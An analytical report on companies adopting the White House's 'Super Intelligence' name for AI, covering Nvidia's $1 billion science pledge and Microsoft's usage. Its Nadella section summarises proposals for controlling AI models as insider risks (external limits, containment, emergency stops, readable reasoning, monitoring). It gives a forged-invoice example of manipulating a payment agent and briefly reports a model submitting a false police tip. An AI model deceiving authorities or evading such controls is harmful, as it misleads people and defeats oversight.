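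Securities law applies a similar test to protect investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and courts regularly dismiss complaints based on a company's vaguely optimistic statements.

Investors' reaction to Salesforce's results of 2 December gives a good idea of what they consider important. Wheatley reports that the company forecast revenue of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion for the next quarter, when analysts expected $12.34 billion, and that the shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading. The earnings forecast was also below expectations. Investors plainly used these numbers. The statement "AIForce is officially SIForce" contains no number and no new information about the business. It would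 be different if Salesforce told investors that SIForce was a new and more capable product, or that customers were paying extra for it, when only the name had changed.

Musk's promise is even weaker as a legal commitment. He made it to a stranger on X who gave nothing in return, so there is no contract to enforce. A statement about future plans can be fraud if the speaker never meant to carry them out, but an investor who sued would also have to show that the choice between SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI mattered to the company's value. Musk could probably keep the old name indefinitely without legal consequences.

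## Nvidia's $1 billion for US science, 8 October

Nvidia used the new name but did not rename anything. On Thursday 8 October, the day before Benioff's post, it announced commitments to American scientific research over the next five years, which it values at $1 billion. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company was "putting advanced Super Intelligence in the hands of America's scientists".

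Nvidia announced its pledge at "Science: A New Golden Age", a White House event in Washington. The administration also presented a larger package there, which the White House described in *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026) put the total at more than $6 billion, from federal agencies, technology companies, universities and philanthropies. If that total includes Nvidia's pledge, Nvidia's share is about a sixth.

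### Cash or computers

Huang called the pledge "a $1 billion investment", and *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (Lilly, 2026) called it a "massive financial pledge". Both phrases suggest cash. Nvidia's more careful wording, also given in *NVIDIA Commits $1 Bln To Advance U.S. Science Over Five Years* (dpa-AFX, 2026), is "commitments valued at $1 billion". A company needs to put a value on in-kind contributions, meaning goods or services such as computing time, but not on cash.

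Two other descriptions support this. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the White House counted Nvidia's $1 billion as part of $2.4 billion from 11 companies in AI tools and compute credits, which are prepaid rights to use someone's computers. On 2 December, Nvidia described its pledge as computing resources, staff and expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*. "Staff" presumably means Nvidia engineers working alongside scientists, and Nvidia would be paying many of those engineers anyway.

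So most of the $1 billion is probably in kind, though some cash is possible.

### The three channels

Nvidia said the commitments would go to university research, American quantum computing, and cloud providers that serve government needs. It did not say how much each would get.

The university channel seems to provide computing resources. In *英伟达拟5年投入10亿美元*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 杨宸 (Yang Chen) describes it as helping American universities obtain computing power and SI infrastructure. If so, a physics department would receive time on Nvidia machines, or the machines themselves, but no money to hire a postdoc. Nvidia does not appear to have named any universities or explained how they can apply.

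It is also unclear whether the universities would pay anything. If Nvidia sold a university a $10 million computer cluster for $6 million, it could call the $4 million discount a contribution to science. It would still make a profit, because the cluster would cost roughly $3 million to produce.

The quantum channel is harder to classify. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can represent combinations of 0 and 1 and are easily disturbed. To correct the resulting errors, engineers spread one piece of information over many qubits and measure some of them repeatedly. An ordinary computer then has to work out the errors from the measurements, fast enough to keep up with them. Nvidia doesn't sell quantum processors, but its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI systems run on, work well for this decoding. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia's researchers are also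 building open models to help with error correction.

Support for quantum computing could therefore mean free GPUs, free software or engineers' time. IBM made a comparable in-kind pledge in July, offering up to $50 million in access to quantum computers over five years, according to GovConWire. But Nvidia also buys shares in quantum companies, and its venture arm invested in PsiQuantum and Quantinuum in September 2025. If Nvidia counts such purchases towards the $1 billion, it would get assets in return for part of its pledge. The December description makes this less likely, because it mentions neither cash nor shares.

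Support for cloud providers is the least like a donation, because the direct recipients are companies. Nvidia has not named them or said what they will receive, which could be chips, discounts, engineering help or capital. It had already invested $2 billion each in CoreWeave and Nebius in early 2026, cloud companies that buy its GPUs in large numbers.

Scientists could still benefit. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, told Nvidia that the national laboratories have 40,000 scientists and engineers and that, because of cost, about 75% of the tokens they use would have to come from open models hosted by providers. Tokens are the small units of text or data that a model processes, and open models are ones that anyone can download and adapt. Cloud companies with government contracts are obvious candidates to host these models for the laboratories.

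### The Genesis Mission

Nvidia tied its pledge to the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the mission under Gil's direction. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Success will be difficult to judge because there is no agreed unit for scientific productivity.

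The main project is a shared platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers, experimental equipment, AI systems and data. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) calls it "the world's most powerful scientific platform". A materials scientist, for example, might now run a simulation, collect the results, write them up and decide what to simulate next. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, described a project with Argonne National Laboratory that cuts this kind of work from weeks to days.

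The Department of Energy made the first awards on 22 July 2026, choosing nearly 300 projects, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, counts 278. More than 5,000 teams had sent in proposals, so about one in 18 succeeded. Wilkinson reports that the department had offered $293 million, or about $1 million per project if these teams received all of it.

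The department's rules gave companies a good chance of taking part. Large teams had to include a private partner to apply, and the department encouraged small teams to find one too. Wilkinson found that the winning teams included more companies than universities, national laboratories or non-profits.

The administration announced the second phase at the October event. Constantin reports that Nvidia is collaborating on several of the awards, in quantum computing, fusion, microelectronics and particle accelerator design. By December, Buck was saying that Nvidia was involved in all 14 second-phase challenges and roughly 60% of the first-phase projects (more than 170). Involvement can range from having a few engineers on a weekly call to providing many GPUs, so these counts are weak evidence of how much of the $1 billion Nvidia has delivered.

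In one second-phase project, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Nvidia and others are building a digital twin (a detailed computer model) of SPARC, a fusion reactor that is supposed to produce more energy than it takes in by 2028. Operators of a new reactor have to find settings that keep the hot fuel stable, and each real experiment is slow and expensive. With a good enough model, they could try most settings on a computer first. Gil hopes this will bring SPARC to energy gain within weeks or months of starting up. He compared this with the nearly 20 years it took Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the only place to have achieved fusion energy gain so far.

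Some of the government's money may have come from funds for other research. Zhang writes that Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. If those reports are right, the programme's headline figures overstate the net gain to American science, though this would not affect Nvidia's contribution.

### What Huang meant by "Super Intelligence"

Some reports could give the impression that Nvidia was paying for research into superintelligence in the older sense. The Chinese news agency 财联社 (Cailian) ran the headline *英伟达承诺5年投入10亿美元助力美国“超级智能”* (2026), which can be translated as "Nvidia pledges $1 billion over five years to support American 'super intelligence'". Chinese has no capital letters and is normally written without spaces between words, so a Chinese translation loses the capitals and the space that distinguish the administration's "Super Intelligence" from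 the older "superintelligence".

The pledge is for scientific computing. Replacing "Super Intelligence" with "AI" in Huang's sentence would not change the promise, which is that Nvidia will give scientists advanced AI to speed up work in medicine, energy and materials. None of the three channels is for building a system that outperforms the best human minds. Cailian explains later in its report that Nvidia and other technology companies increasingly use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, in line with the administration's preference.

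Huang's usage had changed quickly. When Nvidia joined an earlier science project with the National Science Foundation, MeriTalk quoted him saying "AI is the engine of modern science". Nvidia's *Powering the Next American Century*, an account of a talk about Genesis held before the naming order, also uses "AI" throughout its argument about energy. Huang was still saying "AI" to reporters after the White House lunch on 29 September. Nine days later he used "Super Intelligence" in a written statement about a presidential programme, for release at a White House event.

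On the same day, Trump called people who say "Artificial Intelligence" the enemy. His post probably did not influence Huang's wording, because companies generally draft and approve such statements in advance. The order and the audience are better explanations. A supplier that wants to be a leading partner in a federal programme has an obvious reason to use the government's name for it, and the change is easy to make.

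### How large the pledge is

Nvidia's $1 billion is $200 million a year if spread evenly over five years. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the three months to 25 January 2026, 73% more than a year earlier. For the full fiscal year, its revenue was about $216 billion and it spent about $18.5 billion on research and development.

| Compared with | Amount | Nvidia's pledge |
|---|---|---|
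| Nvidia's revenue, fiscal 2026 | About $216 billion | $200 million a year is less than 0.1%, or about eight hours of sales |
| Nvidia's research and development, fiscal 2026 | About $18.5 billion | $200 million a year is about 1% |
| Federal agencies' promises to Genesis, July 2026 | More than $5 billion | $1 billion is just under a fifth |
| Partners' promises to Genesis, July 2026 | More than $800 million | $1 billion is about a quarter more |
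| Promises by 11 companies, October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $1 billion is about 42% |

The pledge is tiny for Nvidia but large for the programme. It is more than three times the $293 million that the Energy Department offered to research teams, and twice the $500 million promised by AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs. OpenAI promised $200 million, which leaves about $700 million from the other eight companies, including Anthropic and Google.

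The comparison with the agencies makes Nvidia's share look too big because its pledge runs for longer than at least some of theirs. The agencies' $5 billion, announced in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), includes money for the current and next budget years. GovConWire reports that the Department of War alone expected its commitments to pass $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion the year after. The second figure is more than six times Nvidia's annual average.

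At roughly $40,000 for a GPU and its share of the server, $1 billion would buy about 25,000 GPUs. That is a quarter of the 100,000 planned for the larger of two supercomputers that Nvidia and Oracle are building at Argonne.

### What it might cost Nvidia

If Nvidia gives away hardware and counts it at the sale price, the cost to the company is much lower than $1 billion. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, was about 71% in fiscal 2026. At that margin, hardware priced at $1 billion would cost Nvidia about $290 million to make, or $58 million a year.

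The margin was higher in the last quarter of that year, at 75%, which would bring the cost down to $250 million. (A $4.5 billion charge early in the year, on chips that US export rules kept it from selling to China, had pulled down the annual figure.)

These sums are only an illustration, because the gross margin is an average over everything Nvidia sells and the pledge also includes staff, whose cost is mostly wages. Production cost is a better guide when chips are plentiful, but when customers are waiting for every GPU Nvidia can make, giving one to a university means losing a sale, and the true cost is close to the full price. Demand in 2026 has mostly been strong, so $290 million is probably too low for any hardware that Nvidia hands over soon.

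A university laboratory that would otherwise have paid $1 million for computing time saves $1 million, whatever Nvidia spent to provide it. The contribution is worth less than its stated value to a laboratory that would never have bought that much computing time or has no staff who can use it.

### How much could come back as sales

Free computing time brings Nvidia no revenue at first, but it may bring some later, because scientists usually write their programs for the machines they have. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips, and moving a large program to a rival's chips can take months. A doctoral student who spends five years on free Nvidia machines will probably ask for Nvidia machines in her first grant application. AMD has the same incentive, which may help explain why it made the second-largest pledge.

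Cash for cloud companies could return to Nvidia much faster. Huang told analysts in August 2025 that a large AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt of power, and that about $35 billion of this goes to Nvidia. On those figures, Nvidia receives 58% to 70% of the money spent on a new data centre.

If Nvidia gave cloud companies $300 million in cash and they spent it all on data centres, about $175 million to $210 million would come back to Nvidia as sales. After the cost of making the chips, its gross profit would be roughly $125 million to $150 million, so the contribution would have a net cost of about half the $300 million. But if the cloud companies had planned to buy the same chips anyway, the contribution would bring in no extra sales and Nvidia would bear the full cost.

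The US government was already a good customer of Nvidia's. In October 2025, Nvidia announced systems for Los Alamos National Laboratory, including Mission, which is due to run classified work from late 2027. Argonne and Los Alamos are to get seven new Nvidia-based systems between them. Nvidia announced all of these a year before its $1 billion pledge, so they are poor evidence that the pledge won it any federal business.

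### How much of it was new

In its account of Nvidia's 2 December post, EconoTimes dates the $1 billion commitment to July. Constantin and Wilkinson both reported it as news on 8 October, and Wilkinson included it among the "latest private-sector investments".

Most or all of the pledge appears to have become public only in October. Cailian reports that on 22 July the Energy Department counted just over $800 million from all its partners, less than Nvidia's $1 billion alone. By December the total had risen by about $1.7 billion, to $2.5 billion from 70 partners, which is enough to include Nvidia's whole pledge. EconoTimes may have the month wrong, or Nvidia may have committed privately in July and waited for the October event to publicise it.

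If the July date is right, Nvidia decided on the money two months before Trump announced the new name and added only the label afterwards. Even if the October date is right, nine days is very little time to plan and approve a five-year programme. Nvidia would probably have offered much the same support if Trump had never renamed AI.

Some of the work may also have been under way already. Nvidia had been an industry partner in Genesis since late 2025, when it listed open AI models for science among the partners' planned work. It has worked with the national laboratories for more than two decades. Without an itemised list, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the $1 billion it would have spent anyway.

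### Legal caveats and progress by December

Nvidia usually ends its press releases by warning that statements about the future involve risks and that actual results may be materially different. The warning begins "Certain statements in this press release". The Argonne announcement includes it, and the $1 billion announcement presumably does too.

The paragraph has a legal purpose. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a listed company gets some protection from shareholder lawsuits over its forecasts and plans if it labels them as such and gives a meaningful warning. Nvidia's plan to provide $1 billion of support by 2031 is an example. If Nvidia provided only $600 million because its business had shrunk, shareholders would have little chance of winning a lawsuit over the shortfall.

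The intended beneficiaries would not find it much easier to sue. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to give, especially when a particular charity has relied on it, such as by starting work on a building. No university could show such reliance from the announcement alone, since Nvidia did not promise any of them a particular amount. A signed agreement to supply a named laboratory with a set number of GPU-hours would give that laboratory a much stronger claim.

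By early December Nvidia had published counts of the projects it was involved in, but apparently not the amount of support it had delivered or a list of the universities, quantum companies or cloud providers chosen to receive it. At an even pace, it would have delivered about $30 million by then. A slow start would be normal, because universities need time to choose projects and install equipment. Nvidia has not promised any particular share of the total in the first year.

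## Satya Nadella's use of the term at Microsoft, September to November

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, adopted the new name on Saturday 10 October, the day after Benioff and two days after Huang. He used it in an essay about security, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), which he posted on X and on his personal website. His motives are harder to judge than Benioff's or Huang's because Microsoft had already used the older word, "superintelligence", for almost a year.

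### Microsoft's language before the order

Microsoft launched a "humanist superintelligence" team in November 2025, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the Microsoft AI division, led the team. The division explained the idea in an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, and promised better healthcare and new ways of generating energy. It spelled "superintelligence" as one word, shortened the full phrase to "HSI", and titled one section of the essay "Containment is necessary".

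Suleyman went further in an interview that December. He said Microsoft would stop developing any system that had "the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). Bloomberg used the two-word spelling nine months before Trump did. In March 2026, Business & Finance's *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2026), datelined Redmond, where Microsoft has its headquarters, made a similar case. It described an "inflection point on the journey to" superintelligence, so superintelligence was still something to be reached.

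Nadella tended to use plainer words. In June he wrote about the future of companies in "an AI-driven economy", a phrase quoted in Battelle Media's *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (2026). In a July essay he complained that customers "pay for intelligence twice", first in money to the model's provider, and then by revealing the private knowledge that makes the model useful to them. *Nadella's Half-Drawn Ledger*, a critique of that essay, points out that he had a commercial stake in the argument.

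On 13 September, nine days before Trump's UN speech, Nadella responded to a call from Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI development. He said any pursuit of superintelligence had to help humanity, Compton (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* paraphrases him in nearly the same words, which suggests that "superintelligence" was his term, not a reporter's. He also spoke of "the AI we build". He supported deliberate pacing and stronger safeguards, and according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026), he also backed the use of AI evaluators, who test what models can do.

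### The proposals of 10 October

Nadella began his October essay with the problem that nobody can trace a frontier model's answer back to particular training data or to particular weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. With ordinary software, such as a payroll program that pays someone twice, a programmer can find the line of code responsible. Companies nevertheless give frontier models their most sensitive data and let them take "mission-critical actions".

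Nadella set aside "the hard problem of alignment" and treated the risk from models as a security problem. Companies already employ people who could do them great harm, and they manage that risk by checking identities, limiting access and keeping logs. He would handle models the same way, as "insider risks". A model doesn't have to be malicious to be an insider risk, since it can make a mistake or an attacker can take control of it.

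Nadella's main technical proposal is to keep the controls on a model outside the model. He traced this to a 1970s principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. In practice, he would separate the model from its harness (the software that runs its work) and from the set of actions available to it.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and a thief uses a forged invoice to trick the model into sending him $80,000. If the only safeguard is an instruction to be careful, the thief gets the money. If the payment system blocks any transfer above $10,000 without a manager's approval, the payment fails, because the model can't change the limit. But the thief could still send eight forged invoices for $10,000 each. External limits reduce the damage a compromised model can do, but they don't help much when the model is allowed to take the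 harmful action.

Most of Nadella's seven principles deal with problems the limits don't prevent. Under them, a company shouldn't rely on one model for an important outcome, or let a model check its own work. Every meaningful action should leave "tamper-proof human readable evidence". Engineers should keep testing the whole system, including how it handles failures and attacks. The organisation using a model should decide what the model can reach, and audits shouldn't depend on the model being audited. When something goes wrong, the people affected should be told promptly, and the industry should learn which controls failed.

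News coverage focused on the remaining principle, containment. "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," Nadella wrote. He compared containment to an emergency brake, saying an authorised person should always be able to pause a model or shut it down in the middle of a task.

Stopping an agent partway through a task is hard because it may have changed a supplier's bank details in one database but not in another, so engineers would have to build a way to undo unfinished work. Somebody also has to notice the problem in time, so the brake would probably help more in a task that takes hours than in one that takes seconds. Nadella accepted that more advanced models would need better containment technology, and he wanted the industry to agree on standards for it.

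He also called it "non-negotiable" that people be able to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He rejected "neuralese", reasoning in a form that people can't read, as an excuse for secrecy. But he didn't think readable reasoning was enough, because nobody yet knows how to make models' outputs consistently faithful. Using a second model to monitor the first can help, or leave a company with what he called "nested black boxes".

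Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, discussed Nadella's essay alongside recent disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI, including one that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a police homicide case. Constantin's *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026) reports that Suleyman and Musk responded to Nadella's post.

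### How often he used the name

In *Satya Nadella and Marc Benioff, Toadies* (2026), published the next day, the technology blogger Nick Heer counted four uses of "super intelligence" in the essay and none of "artificial". He called this "spineless" because no law required it.

Heer's count is right if it includes the title. The phrase appears three times in the body, and Nadella also used the abbreviation "SI" once, which Heer didn't mention. Neither "artificial" nor "AI" appears anywhere.

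Heer also wrote that Nadella otherwise called the technology "intelligence", out of embarrassment. This part of the charge is weaker, because Nadella used "intelligence" on its own only three times and had already used it that way in July, before there was any order. His usual word was "model", which he used more than 25 times. An engineer writing about the security of models could easily go several paragraphs without needing the term "AI".

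In the remaining five places, counting the title and the abbreviation, Nadella used the administration's term where most writers would have written "AI". Constantin and Deccan Chronicle both changed the term back to "AI" when they described what the essay was about, although the essay never mentions AI.

### "He named it"

Nadella defended the name in an interview with Reed Albergotti of Semafor, published on 21 October. Some accounts date the defence to November because Quasim (2026) covered it on 3 November in *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks*.

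When Albergotti asked about the name, Nadella referred the question to the president, saying "He named it." He added that "it's as good a name as anything as far as I'm concerned".

Nadella attributed the name to Trump and said that he didn't mind it, which is barely a defence. He didn't argue that current systems deserve the name, as the White House did, or that "artificial" was misleading. In the remarks that Quasim quotes, he also didn't mention that Microsoft had had a superintelligence team since the previous year, though that answer would have suited the company best.

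He said much more about safety. He called the scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and data, an empirical finding that had worked far better than he expected in 2018, but said alignment "seems elusive". He was still worried a month later, when he said at the DealBook conference that if alignment doesn't happen, "we are in a world of hurt" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *Satya Nadella at DealBook*). The security argument in the October essay was evidently more than an occasion to use the president's phrase.

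Nadella was less consistent about the phrase. In mid-November he called himself "AGI-pilled" about the economy, according to Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and Trump wanted to retire the word "artificial".

On 6 December he published another essay, *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (2026). He said he was glad to have the "White House Super Intelligence Accord" and the "SI Force", which are the names of a document and a government body. He referred to the technology itself as "AI", writing that "every AI system" a company deploys should produce a result that someone can verify.

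### Deference or continuity

The simplest way to compare the two explanations is to set out what Nadella and his company wrote before and after 29 September.

| Date | Wording | What it referred to |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to March 2026 | "superintelligence", "HSI" (Microsoft AI) | Mostly a future system |
| June and July 2026 | "AI", "intelligence" (Nadella) | Current technology |
| 13 September | "AI", and probably "superintelligence" (Nadella) | What companies are building, and a goal to pursue |
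| 10 October | "Super Intelligence", "SI" (Nadella) | Systems that companies already use |
| 6 December | "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official names, otherwise "AI" and "intelligence" (Nadella) | The accord and the Super Intelligence Force, and current technology |

The case for continuity rests mainly on the ideas. Microsoft AI's first essay on humanist superintelligence already discussed containment, and Nadella was insisting on human control two weeks before the order. Microsoft AI had also written "AI – HSI – is how we rebuild," as though the two terms meant much the same thing. Nadella's company had spent a year promoting superintelligence, so he would not have found the phrase "Super Intelligence" strange.

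In September, superintelligence was something that companies might pursue, but four weeks later Nadella was writing about "today's Super Intelligence systems", which his customers had already installed. The only comparison he offered was that frontier models are "more capable than traditional software systems", and a system can meet that standard without outperforming any human expert. The change in meaning came from the order, which applied the name to existing technology, and not from any technical advance in those four weeks.

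Nadella's wording also suggests that he was following the White House. He used two capitalised words and the abbreviation "SI", as Trump's order does, whereas Microsoft had previously used one word and "HSI". The "Super Intelligence Era" in his title echoes the order's name, as Benioff's post had. If Nadella had been continuing Microsoft's earlier usage, he would probably have kept its spelling and meaning, and would have had no reason to avoid "AI".

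The ideas seem to be Microsoft's own, but Nadella seems to have borrowed the name from Trump, as he more or less said himself. His motive is much less clear, and could have been fear, courtesy or indifference. His essay came two days after Trump's "enemy" post, which was plenty of time to change five phrases. But if he had been frightened, he probably wouldn't have gone back to "AI" by December. "Toady" seems too strong for someone who used the president's term conspicuously in one essay and then mostly stopped.

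### What Microsoft promised

In the October essay, Nadella doesn't promise anything about a Microsoft product by a specific date. He usually writes "we", as in "we need to continuously test the entire system", and generally seems to mean every company that uses these models. Where he is more specific, he says that "orgs" should be able to set their own controls. He wants industry standards but doesn't say who would write them, and he doesn't offer to have Microsoft follow a draft in the meantime.

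| Proposal for the industry | What would have been a promise by Microsoft |
|---|---|
| An authorised person can stop a model mid-task | A stop control in every Microsoft agent by a stated date |
| Every meaningful action leaves a tamper-proof record | Such records for Microsoft's own agents, open to customers |
| Those affected by a failure hear about it promptly | A maximum number of days before Microsoft tells them |
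| The industry agrees on containment standards | A draft standard, or a commitment to adopt one |

Nadella came closest to describing practice with the statement that "we are now beginning to apply these same principles to SI inside the enterprise". By his account the work had started, but he did not say where or how far it had got.

In the Semafor interview he was slightly more concrete. Quasim reports that Microsoft's approach is to put controls outside the model, use several models and make systems less opaque, and that Nadella discussed Agent 365, a product that helps organisations manage and govern their AI agents. Microsoft therefore sells tools for some of what he proposed, which gives him a commercial interest in the proposals, although the advice may still be good. A company that believes it must never trust a single model will want several models and software to supervise them.

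In December 2025, Suleyman made a bigger commitment than anything in the October essay. He said what Microsoft would do if its own research became dangerous, but left the company to decide when that had happened. Signatories to the accord also commit to more than Nadella asked of Microsoft, but Microsoft was not a signatory in September, and Nadella's praise for the accord in December did not bind the company to its terms.

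### Product names by December

Microsoft does not seem to have renamed any product. *Outcome per dollar becomes the frontier metric* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in late November Nadella discussed a pretraining effort called MAI Base 2 and a reinforcement learning system called Rocket. "MAI" presumably stands for Microsoft AI, so the company was still using "AI" in the name of new technology two months after the order. In his December essay, Nadella promoted GitHub Copilot Fusion, which combines several models to write code more cheaply. Neither that name nor Agent 365 includes "SI".

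The same essay shows how far Nadella's vocabulary had moved from the government's. He recommended "decision engines", fast and cheap classifiers that choose from a fixed set of options, such as where to route a customer's request. He described companies using them to decide "when to invoke intelligence", as if the classifiers didn't count as intelligence. Such a classifier would almost certainly count as Super Intelligence under the naming order's definition.

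Nadella's essays and interviews are poor evidence of how Microsoft writes in its securities filings or on its official blogs. A chief executive can quickly change a phrase on his personal site, but lawyers review a company's filings and have good reason to keep the terms that investors and existing contracts already use. A switch to "SI" in Microsoft's annual report would be much stronger evidence that the company had adopted the name than five uses in one essay.

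## Who used the new name by December, and who did not

Trump told the UN in September that he hoped the rest of the world would use the new name too. "Let's see if I have any power," he said. "Maybe I do, and maybe I don't" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). There is good evidence that SpaceX, Salesforce, Nvidia and Microsoft had adopted the name by December, but little that other large companies had. Meta is the company reporters most often add to the list, but it probably doesn't belong there.

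Each company decided for itself whether to use the name. The accord had "Super Intelligence" in its title, but Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported on 12 October that technology companies had no explicit agreement to start calling AI that.

### The October earnings calls

The companies' third-quarter results gave the first good comparison, because executives were describing much the same technology to investors at about the same time. 문 (2026) examined their wording in *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크*, a report for the Korean news site inews24. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, still used "AI". SpaceX wrote "SI" instead of "AI" in its quarterly report, a more formal step than Musk's post on X, though it doesn't show that he had renamed the unit. Microsoft kept "AI" in its results but used "SI" eight times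 in Nadella's letter to shareholders, so his October essay was not his only use of the term.

Alphabet's choice is more surprising, since its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had signed the accord. But signing had little to do with using the new name. Musk and Huang signed and used it, while Benioff and Nadella used it although their companies had not signed. Amazon neither signed nor used the name, although Jeff Bezos had been at the lunch.

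Earnings calls are limited evidence of which name a company uses. Lawyers and investor relations staff usually review the prepared remarks, and analysts compare them with the previous quarter's, so a company has reasons unrelated to Trump to keep its terms. An Alphabet executive might well say "Super Intelligence" at a White House event the week after a call.

Even Musk used both terms. While discussing humanoid robots on Tesla's call on 21 October, he said the company was not yet really using any advanced AI "or SI", 문 reports. It's hard to tell what he meant by "SI". Under the naming order, the two terms cover the same technology, so "or SI" would add nothing. In the older sense, it would mean something far beyond any robot on sale.

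### Meta's older word

Both 문 and Hendrix count Mark Zuckerberg among the executives who adopted the term on an earnings call. According to 문, Zuckerberg said Meta's goal was to bring personalised SI to everyone.

In its written results for the same quarter, however, Meta (2026) quotes Zuckerberg on progress toward "personal superintelligence for everyone", with "superintelligence" as a single lower-case word. That was already his slogan more than a year before Trump's UN speech. He published a letter called "Personal Superintelligence" in July 2025, and Free Press Journal notes that Meta had used the word since June of that year and had renamed its AI team Meta Superintelligence Labs.

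The transcriber of a call chooses the spelling, and a listener could not have known whether Zuckerberg meant the new name unless he pronounced the letters "S" and "I" separately. Meta's own results are better evidence because the company chose the spelling, and they suggest that he had not adopted the new name.

Zuckerberg also used the word differently, for a goal Meta had not yet reached. He described the launch of Muse Wonder, which he called Meta's first frontier model, as a milestone on the way to personal superintelligence. Under the White House definition, Meta reached superintelligence long ago, because the definition covers the software that chooses posts for a Facebook feed.

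Meta was lucky in this respect. Zuckerberg could say a word that presumably pleased the president without changing his slogan, the name of his laboratory or anybody's job title. (Alexandr Wang was still Meta's "chief AI officer" in Giella's article of 6 December.)

### OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple and Scale AI

The evidence for these four is much thinner.

The best dated example for OpenAI comes from its partner Salesforce, which announced ChatGPTforce on 2 December and, presumably with OpenAI's approval, referred to OpenAI's "personal AI agents". OpenAI was already using the older word, "superintelligence", in 2023, when it published an essay on the governance of superintelligence and set up a team to work out how people could control systems much smarter than themselves. So if Sam Altman talks about superintelligence next month, that alone won't show that he has adopted Trump's name.

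Anthropic's Dario Amodei has tended to avoid terms like "Super Intelligence". In an October 2024 essay he used "powerful AI" because he disliked the associations of "AGI". His signature on the accord is weak evidence of what Anthropic now calls its technology.

Apple has an unusual advantage because it has sold its AI features since 2024 as Apple Intelligence, a name that has the initials AI but leaves out "artificial", the word that Trump objects to. *SIgh* (Siegler, 2026), a column of 11 October about the new name, lists "siri ai" among its subjects, which suggests that Apple was also using the old abbreviation for its assistant. This is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how Apple's executives speak.

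Scale AI, which prepares training data for other companies' models, has "AI" in its name. It is unclear whether the company has used the new term.

| Company | Evidence from autumn 2026 | Did it adopt the White House name? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | "AI" in its third-quarter results (문) | Not in its results |
| Amazon | "AI" in its third-quarter results (문) | Not in its results |
| Meta | "personal superintelligence" in its third-quarter results (Meta) | Probably not, since the phrase dates from 2025 |
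| OpenAI | "personal AI agents" in Salesforce's announcement, 2 December | Unclear |
| Apple | "siri ai" as a subject of a column, 11 October (Siegler) | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Amodei's signature on the accord, 29 September | Unclear |
| Scale AI | Only the company's name | Unclear |

### Companies with "AI" in their names

Musk's promise was fairly easy to make because SpaceXAI was one unit of a larger company and its name was about three months old. OpenAI has had its name since 2015. To become OpenSI, it would have to change its corporate registration, apply for new trademarks, move its website and explain to hundreds of millions of users that nothing else had changed.

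The new name would also have a worse abbreviation. "SI" is already the international name for the metric system. Trump's first poll in September offered "superior intelligence" and "supreme intelligence", which he also shortened to SI, so the letters alone don't identify the winning name. Many start-ups have web addresses ending in .ai, which is Anguilla's country code, and the matching .si belongs to Slovenia.

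The obvious compromise is to use the new term in conversation and keep "AI" in the company's name. Guy Zidkia, the founder of mylo AI, told Giella that adopting the term "superintelligence" acknowledges where the industry is already heading, but he has not renamed his company.

Siegler calls the name a "litmus test of fealty" but has some sympathy for the executives who use it. He argues that they have little choice, because a chief executive who refuses puts the company's business and its shareholders' money at risk. This may be true of a speech at the White House. But the president is less likely to read quarterly results, and Alphabet and Amazon evidently thought they had more freedom there.

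### Mixed usage in federal agencies

Federal agencies had to adopt the new name, and the State Department started before the order was issued. Hendrix recounts that after the UN speech, a department official told American diplomats to replace every reference to artificial intelligence in their "documents and positions". Michael Kratsios used the new name at the UN the next day.

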